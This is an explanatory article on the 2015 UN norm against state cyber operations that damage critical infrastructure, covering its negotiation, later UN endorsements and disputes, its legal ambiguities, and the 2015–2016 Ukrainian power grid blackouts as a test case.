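# The UN norm against peacetime cyber operations on critical infrastructure

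## How the norm was written and endorsed

In June 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments recommended that states not violate international law by using cyber means to damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. Critical infrastructure is the systems that a society's vital services depend on, such as electricity, water, hospitals and telecommunications. Each state decides which systems on its own territory qualify. The recommendation, referred to here as the infrastructure norm, is paragraph 13(f) of the group's report. Later that year the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, called on all members to be guided by the report, and states have reaffirmed its recommendations several times since. The infrastructure norm remains voluntary, and diplomats still disagree about whether voluntary norms are enough.

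UN documents use "ICT activity", from "information and communications technologies", for what most people call a cyber operation, meaning the use of software or network access to spy on, alter or disable computer systems. Many such operations only steal information, but those against infrastructure can also disrupt the physical equipment that the computers control. In a power grid, industrial control systems open and close circuit breakers, adjust generators and show operators the state of the lines. An intruder who reaches these systems, even from another country, may be able to cut the power, prevent operators from seeing the state of the lines, or erase the software they need to restore service.

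### Norms, treaties and customary law

International law binds states mainly through treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and ratifying it. Customary law binds states generally, and it arises when states consistently follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. A state that breaches either kind of obligation commits an internationally wrongful act. It must stop the breach and repair the damage, and the injured state may, within limits, respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful.

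A voluntary norm carries none of these legal consequences. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) describes norms as expectations of the international community, against which other states can assess a government's activities and intentions. A government that disregards a norm may face criticism, public accusation and a loss of trust. The report adds that norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits. States repeated this point in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) and agreed that norms do not replace or alter states' binding obligations and rights.

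In *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Grigsby (2015) doubted that the infrastructure norm clarified much. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already prohibits the threat or use of force, and in Grigsby's view it covers disruptive and destructive cyber activity. The objection has some weight, but many such operations may not amount to force. In 2025 states agreed that conduct below that level may still, depending on the circumstances, violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention in another state's affairs, but how those principles apply in a given case remains disputed. The norm at least identifies attacks on infrastructure as operations that states regard as especially serious. However, it covers only activity that breaches a state's international obligations, so applying it still depends on the disputed law.

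### The expert group of 2015

The General Assembly first took up the subject in 1998. From 2004 it convened Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small bodies of state-appointed experts that report by consensus, so a single member can block a text. Four of the six groups agreed on a substantive report, according to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT in the Context* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a volume from UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research.

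The group that reported in 2010 noted that states lacked a shared understanding of norms for their use of ICTs and recommended further dialogue. Its successor agreed in 2013 that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in this field. Kastelic (2026) recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* that the 2013 group discussed norms and law under one agenda item, and the next group separated them. The title of the norms item still included the word "rules", and Kastelic says this led to some of the later confusion between what states expect of one another and what the law obliges them to do.

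The fourth group held four sessions between July 2014 and June 2015, chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Carlos Luís Dantas Coutinho Perez. The United States, Russia and China were members, as were Belarus, Brazil, Colombia, Egypt, Estonia, France, Germany, Ghana, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. Iran and Cuba, which later questioned the group's legitimacy, were not members.

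According to Grigsby, the United States persuaded the group to adopt the infrastructure norm and two others that it had been promoting. Under the three norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, should not harm the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, and should answer requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack. At Russia's request, the group added a last-minute passage stating that accusations against states should be substantiated and that the apparent origin of an operation may not be enough to establish who was responsible. The passage matters for any accusation under the infrastructure norm, because outsiders can seldom see the evidence that links an intrusion to a government.

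The infrastructure norm is one of eleven. Under related norms, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, should protect their own infrastructure, and should weigh all relevant information when an incident occurs, including how difficult it is to establish who was responsible. The rest concern international cooperation, the exchange of information on crime and terrorism, human rights, supply chain integrity and the reporting of software vulnerabilities.

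China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had already proposed a rival approach, an international code of conduct for information security. The experts "noted" that proposal in one sentence but recommended the eleven norms for consideration by all states. The different verbs show which text the experts agreed on, but the United States and Russia had accepted the norms for different purposes. Grigsby reported that within weeks Andrey Krutskikh, the Russian expert, presented them as a step towards new international law.

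### From recommendation to endorsement

Twenty experts cannot commit the whole UN membership, so the report needed the General Assembly's endorsement. In December 2015 the Assembly adopted resolution 70/237, which welcomed the report and called on member states to be guided by it in their use of ICTs. The resolution was adopted without a vote, which means that no delegation insisted on a recorded vote, not that every government would have voted yes. Like most of the Assembly's decisions on matters outside the UN's own administration, it was a recommendation. It referred to the report as a whole and did not single out infrastructure.

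The next expert group, the fifth, ended in June 2017 without a report. Its members could not agree on how international law governs cyber operations, particularly on self-defence and the measures a state may take in response to a wrongful act. The failure showed how little legal agreement there was behind the norms, but they remained in place because the Assembly's 2015 endorsement still stood.

In 2018 the Assembly passed competing Russian and American resolutions on how to continue. Russia's created an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), a negotiating body that every member state could join, and the American one created a sixth expert group. Both groups reached consensus in 2021. Kastelic records that both acknowledged the international commitment to the 2015 norms and accepted that states could develop others over time.

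The OEWG report extended support for the norms beyond the original 20 states, because any member state could take part in the group and object. It also recommended that governments survey how they were implementing the norms. The sixth expert group explained each norm in more detail, and its explanation is now the standard guidance on implementation. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/19, which Russia and the United States had jointly sponsored. The resolution welcomed the sixth group's report and again called on states to be guided by the norms.

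A second OEWG met in eleven sessions between December 2021 and July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. Delegations spoke more than 800 times on rules, norms and principles alone. The General Assembly had told the group to develop the norms and ways of implementing them and, "if necessary", to change them or add rules, so both the states that wanted to implement the existing norms and those that wanted to change or add to them could cite the mandate.

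On 11 July 2025 the group adopted its final report by consensus. States reaffirmed the eleven norms and stressed that damage to critical infrastructure can cascade across regions, endanger the population and lead to escalation. They agreed that new norms could develop while existing ones were being implemented, and noted the possibility of further binding obligations "if appropriate". They left a draft checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms for further discussion because some delegations still had reservations about it. The General Assembly then endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In doing so, the Assembly approved the design of a permanent successor to the group.

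### The Global Mechanism

The successor, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism for short, is the UN's first standing forum on the security of ICTs. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society organisation, describes a five-year cycle with two phases of two years each, followed by a review conference. Each year, the forum holds one week of plenary debate and one week of meetings for two thematic groups. The first group addresses specific security challenges, and the second works on building states' capacity to meet them.

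Making the UN Global Mechanism permanent has not made agreement easier. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the consensus rule gives every state a de facto veto. At the organisational session of 30–31 March 2026, states elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair but could not agree on the agenda for July. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia contested how the chair was nominated. It also reports that Iran and Russia wanted the agenda to follow one paragraph of the agreed mandate more closely, while the European Union and Canada refused to single that paragraph out. The dispute was about more than drafting, since Iran later cited the same paragraph as the Mechanism's instruction to elaborate additional norms.

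States also disagreed over how to appoint the leaders of the thematic groups. The chair proposed to appoint them after consultation, but Russia, Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba wanted member states to approve them by consensus. Germany, France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, among others, suggested ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure as the first topics, while Iran and Russia insisted that all states choose the topics together.

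Some of this had been settled by the first substantive session, on 20–24 July 2026. States adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection, and the chair confirmed four co-facilitators for the thematic groups, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). In the debate on norms, South Africa and Malawi asked the groups to concentrate on the infrastructure norm and the two adjacent norms, on protecting infrastructure and helping states under attack. The groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, so as of 5 December they had produced no recommendation on any norm.

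### The dispute over new and binding rules

Most of the states that spoke in July wanted to carry out the existing norms before writing new ones. The machine-made transcript of the 21 July debate, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026), contains about 35 statements under the norms item, including one for the European Union and one for the Pacific Islands Forum. Only Cuba used the item to call for a binding instrument. Iran and China pressed for new norms, and a few others, such as Brazil and Thailand, were open to them. The United States made no statement on the item and Russia only replied to Ukraine, but both had made their positions clear in the earlier working group. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAMIB, reports that Russia particularly emphasized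 legally binding agreements during the July session.

The case for going further rests partly on legitimacy. Cuba and Iran have argued that a group of 20 could not speak for the whole membership, and that states left out in 2015 should have a chance to shape the framework. In July Cuba denied that the norms enjoy "universal acceptance". That argument has weakened since 2021, because two working groups open to every state, including Cuba and Iran, have reaffirmed the norms by consensus. The complaint about authorship still holds, though, because reaffirming a finished text gives a state less influence than drafting it.

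The other main argument concerns effectiveness. Cuba said norms that depend on political will have not prevented a yearly increase in attacks or the militarisation of cyberspace. Russia argued in the working group that keeping the norms voluntary benefits only the states with more developed capabilities. As evidence of gaps in the framework, Iran cited recent operations that it attributed to the United States and Israel, conducted alongside military attacks on its territory. It asked the chair to compile the existing proposals for additional voluntary norms into one draft, and complained that work on implementation had advanced while new norms had no comparable process.

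Russia has offered the most developed alternative. It tabled a concept for a UN convention on international information security during the second working group and circulated an updated version in December 2024, with Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela as cosponsors. Kastelic describes it as a proposal for a legally binding multilateral treaty. The concept reflects Russia's demand that accusations against states rest on proof. Russia told the working group that this proof must consist of undisputable technical facts, a stricter standard than the 2015 experts' statement that accusations should be substantiated. A treaty on those terms would legally bind states, and it could also make violations harder to allege.

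Opponents of a treaty reply that the problem is compliance. Ukraine said in July that the UN Charter is binding, and that this has not stopped Russia from breaching it. Israel called a treaty premature while states lack broad agreement on key concepts. Small states raised more practical objections. Kiribati, a Pacific island nation with a few international cables and satellite links, said it had neither the delegates nor the experts to spare for an open-ended renegotiation. Tonga, whose national health information system had been hit by ransomware the year before, wanted to use the time to help states apply the existing language.

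Neither side's evidence settles the matter. A rise in attacks shows that voluntary norms have not been sufficient, but not that a treaty would have done better. Ukraine's example shows that a determined state will break binding rules, though such rules may still restrain others. A treaty could also add things that a norm lacks, such as procedures for verification or for settling disputes, and Cuba's proposal included permanent monitoring. It is unclear whether states that reject one another's findings about past attacks could agree on a monitor.

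States' positions were also closer than their speeches made them seem. Brazil told the July session that implementation and new norms can proceed together as long as there is consensus, which is close to what all states had agreed in 2025. China asked for a norm against using cyber means to damage other countries' critical infrastructure, naming energy, transport, water and finance. Much of that is already in the 2015 text. Earlier the same day, Pakistan had called for clear commitments that health care, energy and water are off limits in both peace and conflict. States disagreed over what form protection should take and who should write the rules, but almost no one argued for less of it.

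### What the endorsement proves

In a review of the second working group's debates, Kastelic found that "no State is on the record as explicitly opposing the norms". This is significant because the same delegations bitterly dispute almost everything else. But the finding covers only explicit opposition, and Kastelic also reports that some states questioned the norms' legitimacy or effectiveness. A consensus text also doesn't show why each state chose not to block it. A government that wants a treaty could have accepted the 2025 report because it reaffirmed the norms, because it kept binding obligations on the agenda, or because blocking it would have meant losing the permanent forum.

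Endorsement is weak evidence of customary law as well. The International Court of Justice accepted in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that General Assembly resolutions can help to show that a customary rule exists or is emerging, depending on their content and the conditions of their adoption. The content of these norms counts against a customary rule, because states have described them as voluntary and non-binding each time they reaffirmed them. A state may still owe a legal duty that overlaps with a norm, but that duty must have another source. Whether such a duty exists can be contested. In the working group, Israel and Portugal treated the neighbouring norm on the use of a state's territory as a voluntary expectation, while the Netherlands, the European Union and Iran saw a legal obligation behind it.

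A government's support for the norms in New York does not prove that its intelligence services or armed forces follow them. Israel told the July session that certain states were flouting the norms, and Ukraine described Russian cyberattacks on its energy sector, telecommunications and transport.

The endorsement establishes a common standard for argument. In July, Russia, the leading advocate of binding rules, denied Ukraine's accusations and replied that Ukraine was itself the most brazen violator of the norms. It did not dismiss the voluntary framework.

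## What the text forbids and what it leaves open

A government has to apply a single sentence, paragraph 13(f) of the 2015 United Nations report, to judge accusations like those between Ukraine and Russia under the infrastructure norm. Each of the sentence's five parts leaves a question open.

| Wording of paragraph 13(f), in order | Question left open |
|---|---|
| "A State should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" | Which kinds of help count as support? |
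| "contrary to its obligations under international law" | Which obligation has the state breached? |
| "that intentionally damages critical infrastructure" | Must the damage be physical, and must the state have intended that particular damage? |
| "or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure" | How serious must the disruption be? |
| "to provide services to the public" | Do these words limit only the part about impairment, or the part about damage too? |

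### Conducting and supporting

The norm applies only to states. A criminal gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom does not violate it, although a government that helps the gang might. Under the general rules on state responsibility, a state conducts an operation when any of its organs carries it out. Intelligence services undoubtedly qualify, according to *Scenario 03*, a worked legal example by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) about a power grid.

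Governments can also work through hackers who are formally private. Johanna Weaver (2020), Australia's member of the expert group that reported in 2021, explained in *Submission of Australia's independent expert* that the words "knowingly support" stop states from evading the norm by using proxies. The text does not define support. Paying hackers or supplying their tools would presumably count, but tolerating them might not, and a related norm already asks states not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Because support must be knowing, the norm does not cover the sale of software by a government that did not know what the buyer would do with it.

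Support is a looser link than the law usually requires before a state is responsible for what private hackers do. The Norwegian government's *Norwegian Positions on Selected Questions of International Law Relating to Cyberspace* (2021) gives the legal test as direct instructions, direction or effective control. The difference between the norm and the law may be smaller on Weaver's reading, in which the norm's phrase about legal obligations requires an act attributable to a state. Even so, a government's decision to finance or equip hackers is its own act and could itself breach an obligation.

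### Damage, impairment and the public

The word "intentionally" excludes accidents, such as a spying tool crashing a control system it was only meant to monitor. Malware that spreads by itself is a harder case, because a state may release it to disable one company's computers and end up stopping a port in another country. The state meant to cause damage, but not to the port, and the experts did not say whether that counts as intentional. It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to impairment. The wording in the report's summary, "intentionally damages or otherwise impairs", makes it easier to read the word as covering both verbs.

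The experts also left "damages" undefined. A burnt-out transformer is clearly damaged, but a control computer whose software an intruder has erased may be physically sound and still useless until engineers rebuild it. The ambiguity matters less because the norm also covers impairment, and erasing the software impairs the use of the grid whether or not it counts as damage. The impairment clause sets no minimum duration or number of people affected, so its wording covers a ten-minute power cut as well as a ten-day one. It less clearly covers hidden access to a control system, since an intruder who has not yet interfered with anything has arguably impaired nothing.

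The norm's last phrase, "to provide services to the public", is ambiguous. If it limits only the part about impairment, the norm covers any intentional and unlawful damage to critical infrastructure, whoever the infrastructure serves. If it also limits the part about damage, the norm covers damage only when it impairs a service to the public. The difference matters for a facility that a state regards as critical but that does not directly serve the public, such as a power plant that supplies a single factory, and could matter for an AI data centre.

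The grammar favours the first reading. The sentence names critical infrastructure twice, so each verb has its own object, and the final phrase modifies "use and operation". The later expert group also treated infrastructure and public services as alternatives. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) refers to activities that may affect another state's critical infrastructure "or the delivery of essential public services" there.

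The word "otherwise" supports the narrower reading, because it implies that damage is one way of impairing a service. *It is more than a question of health* (Meyer, 2020), an article for the ICT4Peace Foundation, similarly paraphrased the norm as covering infrastructure "on which the public depends". The summary of the 2015 report omits the phrase about services, which fits the wider reading, but it also omits the reference to international law, so it is not a reliable guide to the norm's details. The two readings lead to the same result for a public power grid.

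The text also leaves open whose infrastructure the norm protects. Paragraph 13(f) omits the words "of another State", which appear in 13(k), on computer emergency response teams. Read literally, the norm could therefore cover a government that shuts down its own population's telephone network in breach of its human rights obligations. The group that reported in 2021 mentioned only effects "in another State" when it advised governments on how to carry out the norm, which suggests that its members had foreign operations in mind.

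### What the 2021 guidance adds

The 2021 report has five paragraphs on the infrastructure norm. These paragraphs and the report's comments on the other ten norms make up the 2021 guidance. The 25 experts began with the dangers that states stressed again in 2025, including cascading effects, such as a power grid failure that stops water pumps, mobile phone masts and payment systems. They also described critical infrastructure as a national asset because a society's vital functions depend on it.

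The experts left each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical but gave examples, including energy, power generation, water and sanitation, health care, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and electoral processes. They also included infrastructure that serves several states, such as the technical systems on which the general availability of the internet depends. A grid operator can thus cite the guidance directly, while an operator in an unlisted sector has to rely on its government's designation.

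Some governments had worried about listing examples. According to *Putting Cyber Norms in Practice* (2021), a guide to implementing the norms, Canada insisted in 2020 that states should decide what is critical, but did not want any definition to implicitly condone attacks on anything else. Weaver raised the same concern in the expert group. The final guidance therefore lets states designate other sectors and states that the list does not condone attacks on them.

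One weakness of national designation is that an attacker may not know what the target state has designated. The 2015 experts recommended that states voluntarily share which categories they consider critical, and the 2021 group repeated the advice, but no state has to publish a list. Designations can also be very broad. Haataja (2022), in *Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure under Norms of Responsible State Behaviour*, counts the subjectivity of the concept among the reasons why the norm makes the law harder to apply. The scope for abuse is limited, though, because designating a facility brings it within the category but doesn't by itself make a foreign operation against it unlawful.

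In the last of the five paragraphs, the experts encouraged governments to adopt policies and laws so that any cyber activity they conduct or support that may affect another state's infrastructure is consistent with the norm and with their legal obligations, and undergoes "comprehensive review and oversight". Weaver had suggested that states with offensive capabilities go further and say publicly who may authorise their use.

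The guidance does not define damage, impairment or support. *Cyber red flags*, from the European think tank interface, argues that the UN norms often lack the clarity and operational guidance needed to prevent irresponsible conduct. This criticism is largely fair for the infrastructure norm, because an officer planning an operation would learn from the guidance why power grids matter and who designates them, but not how much disruption would violate the norm. Kastelic records that, during the second OEWG, some states asked for more guidance on this norm and the two beside it.

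### The legal qualifier

The most important words in the norm are "contrary to its obligations under international law", which limit it to attacks that are already unlawful. Without them, it would discourage every intentional attack on critical infrastructure. Paragraph 10 of the 2015 report supports this reading by stating that norms do not restrict otherwise lawful action. Paragraph 15 of the 2021 report repeats this and adds that norms and law "sit alongside each other".

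On one reading, the norm therefore adds nothing to the law, because it applies only to operations that the law already forbids. If a state lawfully shuts down a foreign power station by cyber means, for example, the norm does not apply. CCDCOE's lawyers similarly conclude from the wording that an attack on foreign infrastructure violates international law only if it breaches some separate obligation. They also doubt that a standalone rule protecting critical infrastructure has emerged, partly because such attacks had become frequent and most had drawn no specific condemnation from the states in a position to react.

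The experts could have left out the qualifier about international law, as they did in paragraph 13(k), on emergency response teams. The United States, which had promoted the infrastructure norm, also left it out when it described the norm in a 2016 statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible state behavior*. The American wording is stricter than the agreed text because it means a state should leave critical infrastructure alone even where the legal position is uncertain.

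The other reading is that the norm adds a political commitment and a shared standard for judging conduct. In the same 2016 statement, the United States said that such norms supplement existing law and could eventually become customary law if states came to treat them as legally required. States in the first OEWG agreed in 2021 that norms give "additional specific guidance" on responsible behaviour, according to the text on UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal. Weaver advised governments to consider the norms alongside their legal obligations.

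Some evidence suggests that governments use the norms in this way. The US Department of Defense said in 2020 that its lawyers advise on how a proposed cyber operation may affect American efforts to promote norms, including the one on critical infrastructure. It admitted that applying the norms to tactical operations was still "a work in progress". Governments also cite the norms in public accusations. In 2018 Australia blamed Russia for the Bad Rabbit ransomware attack and accused it of "total disregard for the agreements it helped to negotiate". Australia referred to both international law and the norms, but the passage that *Putting Cyber Norms in Practice* quotes does not identify a specific legal rule that Russia had broken.

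These readings are compatible, because the first concerns what the norm prohibits and the second how governments use it. The first is hard to fault as an account of the text, and the second explains why diplomats still value the norm, which lets them call an attack irresponsible without first winning a legal argument. But an accused state can contest the accusation on legal grounds. Under Weaver's commentary, a violation requires both an act attributable to the state and a breach of one of its obligations, so a government that can plausibly deny either can also deny violating the norm. It may also claim that its act was justified as a countermeasure or self-defence.

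Disagreement about the law therefore carries over into the norm. In a 2021 United Nations compendium of national positions, Russia accepted that principles such as the non-use of force and non-intervention apply in this field, but said that states should not apply international law to ICTs automatically by simply extending existing concepts. Haataja concludes that the norm's "contradictory legal status" compounds existing uncertainties. That may be too harsh, since the norm did not create the uncertainties and states have at least agreed which targets concern them most. But two governments can still endorse the same sentence and mean different things by it.

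### When a power cut breaks the law

CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical case, shows how much depends on the underlying law. State B's intelligence service hides remote-control equipment in computers that State A's government-owned electricity distributor has bought for its control system. After relations between the two countries worsen, tens of thousands of homes lose power. The control room still receives reports of normal operation, so technicians must restart the network by hand at each site. Many homes have no electricity for days, but nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged.

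Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force unless the territorial state consents, the UN Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence. To decide whether a cyber operation amounts to force, lawyers usually compare its scale and effects with those of a conventional military operation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study by international lawyers that CCDCOE sponsored, lists factors to consider, including the severity of the consequences, how quickly and directly they follow, how invasive the operation is, its military character and the nature of the target. The Norwegian government draws on these factors.

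An operation that kills people or destroys equipment could clearly count as force. Opinion is divided on disruption without physical harm. Norway's government holds that digital sabotage of a power grid could amount to force if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state. CCDCOE doubts that the power cut in its scenario would amount to force. If the outage lasted only a few hours and affected only homes, it would almost certainly not qualify, even on Norway's view.

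The threshold for an armed attack, which gives the victim a right to defend itself by force, is higher still. Singapore stated in the UN compendium that a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure might meet this threshold without any physical destruction. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that some of its experts took a similar view of severe effects without physical destruction. Few governments would consider a short residential blackout an armed attack.

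The length of a power outage matters less under the rule against intervention, which prohibits a state from coercing another on matters that the other may decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Norway's government gives the example of temporarily shutting down the power supply to compel a state to take a course of action. Singapore also regards attacks on infrastructure as intervention if they are meant to coerce its government. If State B cut the power to make State A change its treatment of the minority, State B broke the rule even if State A refused.

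Coercion would be much harder to show if State B had instead wanted to test its equipment, or to punish State A without demanding anything. State A would probably also have trouble proving the motive, since an attacker that hides its role has little reason to announce what it wants. The infrastructure norm refers to intentional damage, but a state can intentionally cut the power without trying to force a political decision.

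Governments disagree about whether sovereignty, a state's supreme authority within its territory, is also a rule that a cyber operation can break. If it is, it could prohibit operations that involve neither force nor coercion. Norway and Switzerland say it is a rule, and Singapore accepts that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty in certain circumstances. In the best-known dissent, the United Kingdom's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in a 2018 speech that sovereignty is a general principle and does not separately prohibit cyber operations below the level of intervention.

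Governments that accept the rule still have to say when an operation breaks it. Norway considers the nature of the operation, the scale of the intrusion and the consequences. Physical damage may easily qualify, and so may a loss of functionality, for instance when malware encrypts data and makes them unusable for a substantial period. Interference with inherently governmental functions, such as elections, tax collection or defence, may also break the rule, even without damage. Switzerland uses similar criteria but says that their exact meaning is open to debate. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* reports that states have no agreed criteria or threshold for remote operations.

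CCDCOE calls the sovereignty question in its power grid example controversial. The operators could fully reverse the effects, and nothing broke. But State A had to send emergency responders and generators, and some lawyers would argue that this deprived it of part of its freedom to run its own affairs. That argument becomes weaker as the outage becomes shorter. A short outage does less to weaken the argument from lost functionality, because a distribution network that cannot deliver electricity is not functioning, even if the outage lasts only an afternoon. Still, Norway refers to a "substantial period", so even this argument is open to doubt.

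Human rights law is another possible basis for a complaint. The 2015 experts wrote that states must respect and protect human rights when they use ICTs, and a power cut that reached a hospital or a dialysis patient's home could threaten the rights to life and health. But a state generally owes these duties only to people under its jurisdiction, and Norway's government holds that using cyber means does not change who those people are. State B does not govern the residents of State A or control the area where they live, and it is disputed whether remote control over their electricity is enough to establish jurisdiction. Human rights law would therefore be a stronger basis for a complaint if a government had cut off its own population's power.

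Weaver's commentary counts breaches of treaties as well as customary law. If State B had promised State A in an energy agreement not to interfere with State A's supply, even a brief cut could violate that promise. The same operation by a state with no such agreement might not be unlawful. The scope of the norm therefore varies from one state to another, because "its obligations" refers to the obligations of the state conducting the operation.

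If the blackout is short, with no demand and no relevant treaty, whether it violates the infrastructure norm depends mainly on a government's view of sovereignty. Norway could reasonably call the operation unlawful and a violation of the norm. If the state responsible held the view Wright set out, it could say that it had broken no rule and had therefore respected the norm. Neither paragraph 13(f) nor the 2021 guidance settles the disagreement.

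### "Peacetime" and armed conflict

The word "peacetime" does not appear in paragraph 13(f) or anywhere else in the 2015 report, though people often describe the norm as a peacetime one. One prominent source for that description is a 2016 statement in which the United States described the norms as applying "during peacetime" and addressing activities outside armed conflict. This position is coherent because another body of law already governs what the parties to a war may do to each other's infrastructure. But it is one government's account of the norms, and the agreed text contains no such limit.

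If the norm still applies in wartime, its legal qualifier determines what it covers. A state's obligations then include international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how parties to an armed conflict may fight. A cyberattack that breached those rules would also contradict the norm, while one that complied with all the state's legal obligations would not. On the American reading, the law would still forbid the unlawful attack, but the norm would not apply to it. The two readings therefore differ little in practice, mostly in what governments can accuse one another of.

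Several governments have not confined the norms to peacetime. According to Kastelic, many states in the second OEWG saw cyber operations during armed conflict and ransomware as among the most significant threats to critical infrastructure, and some responded by calling for compliance with the relevant norms. Ukraine, a country at war, also complained about Russian attacks on its energy sector in July 2026.

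Humanitarian law was a sensitive subject for the experts. The 2015 group listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming humanitarian law as their source. The 2021 group named it, noted that it applies only in armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. The UN Charter still governs whether a state may use force at all.

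The principle of distinction allows a party to a conflict to attack military objectives but not civilian ones. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Norway's government applies both principles to cyber operations, and adds that medical services and objects indispensable to the population's survival, such as drinking water systems, have special protection.

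Power grids are a difficult case because the same lines can supply homes and military bases. A part of the grid that makes an effective contribution to military action may become a military objective if disabling it offers a definite military advantage. An attacker would still have to weigh the effect on civilians. The residential blackout in CCDCOE's scenario would fail the test of distinction if it counted as an attack, but lawyers disagree about whether interrupting a service without physical damage legally counts as one.

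These rules apply only to operations connected with an armed conflict. A state at war with one neighbour cannot use them to justify an unrelated operation against a third country's grid. A state at peace also cannot justify causing a blackout by saying that the grid supplied an army base, because the grid's status as a military objective would not permit an attack outside an armed conflict.

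## The blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, the day the UN General Assembly endorsed the experts' report, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and left about 225,000 customers without power. This was the first cyber operation known to have disrupted a power grid. A second operation cut power to part of Kyiv a year later. The United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States have since blamed Russian military intelligence for both, which makes the blackouts the first real test of the infrastructure norm, though an imperfect one because Russia and Ukraine were arguably already at war.

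### What the outages did

In February 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security published an investigation of the first blackout, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, now available from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security. The investigators interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not examine the technical evidence themselves. They learned that the attacks on the three companies began within half an hour of one another, and that intruders had also entered three other organisations without disrupting their operations.

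Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, lost 30 substations for three hours from about 3:35 p.m., according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Early reports put the number of affected customers at 80,000, and the total rose once it became clear that two other companies had lost power too. The British government later said that 230,000 people lost power for one to six hours. A customer is usually a household or business, so the number of people without electricity was probably higher than either figure.

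Staff restored power the same day by operating the equipment manually. The intruders had tried to delay them by erasing software on control computers, disabling communications devices in substations and interfering with backup power. At one company they also flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage. The control systems took longer to restore, and *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), by the industrial security firm Dragos, reported that some locations went without automated control for a year or more.

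The second blackout was shorter. A transmission substation just outside Kyiv stopped supplying the northern part of the city's right bank at 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, and engineers had restored power by 1:05 a.m., according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). Vsevolod Kovalchuk, acting director of the national grid company Ukrenergo, put the loss at 200 megawatts, about a fifth of what Kyiv uses at night. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* reports him saying that engineers began restoring supply manually within 30 minutes and finished in about 75 minutes. The number of people affected is uncertain, because Dragos gave no figure and an estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 in a University of Plymouth blog is second-hand.

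The blackouts were small relative to Ukraine's whole electricity system. SANS and E-ISAC rated the 2015 attack's impact on that system as low, though they thought the affected companies would call it high or critical. The harm to the public is harder to judge. Kastelic wrote in a 2021 UNIDIR study, *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*, that the exact consequences of the first blackout remain unknown, and noted that researchers have linked power cuts elsewhere to higher mortality.

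### Applying the norm

Intent is the easiest part of the norm to establish. In 2015 people operated the breakers remotely and then obstructed the repairs, which rules out an accident. In 2016 the attackers used software that, according to Dragos, was useless for espionage and had no real function other than causing power cuts.

In a later reassessment of the 2016 attack, Dragos argued that the attackers switched off the power as a first step and then tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can destroy it. They were probably trying to cause physical destruction, but the attempt on the relays failed. The norm refers to activity that damages infrastructure and does not mention attempts, so the failed attempt would probably not violate it, though the power cut would still count as impairment.

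Both operations clearly impaired a public service, since homes lost power. The 2015 operation arguably also caused damage in the narrow physical sense, because SANS and E-ISAC found that some of the disabled substation devices could not be recovered.

If the American allegations are true, the blackouts meet the norm's condition that a state conducted the operation. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), a grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They belonged to Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. An armed forces unit is an organ of the state, so nobody would have to prove that Moscow directed or supported private hackers. The grand jury also alleged that preparations for the first blackout began in late spring 2015. If so, Russian officers were breaking into the three companies' networks at about the time a Russian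 expert was helping to finish the norm in the UN group.

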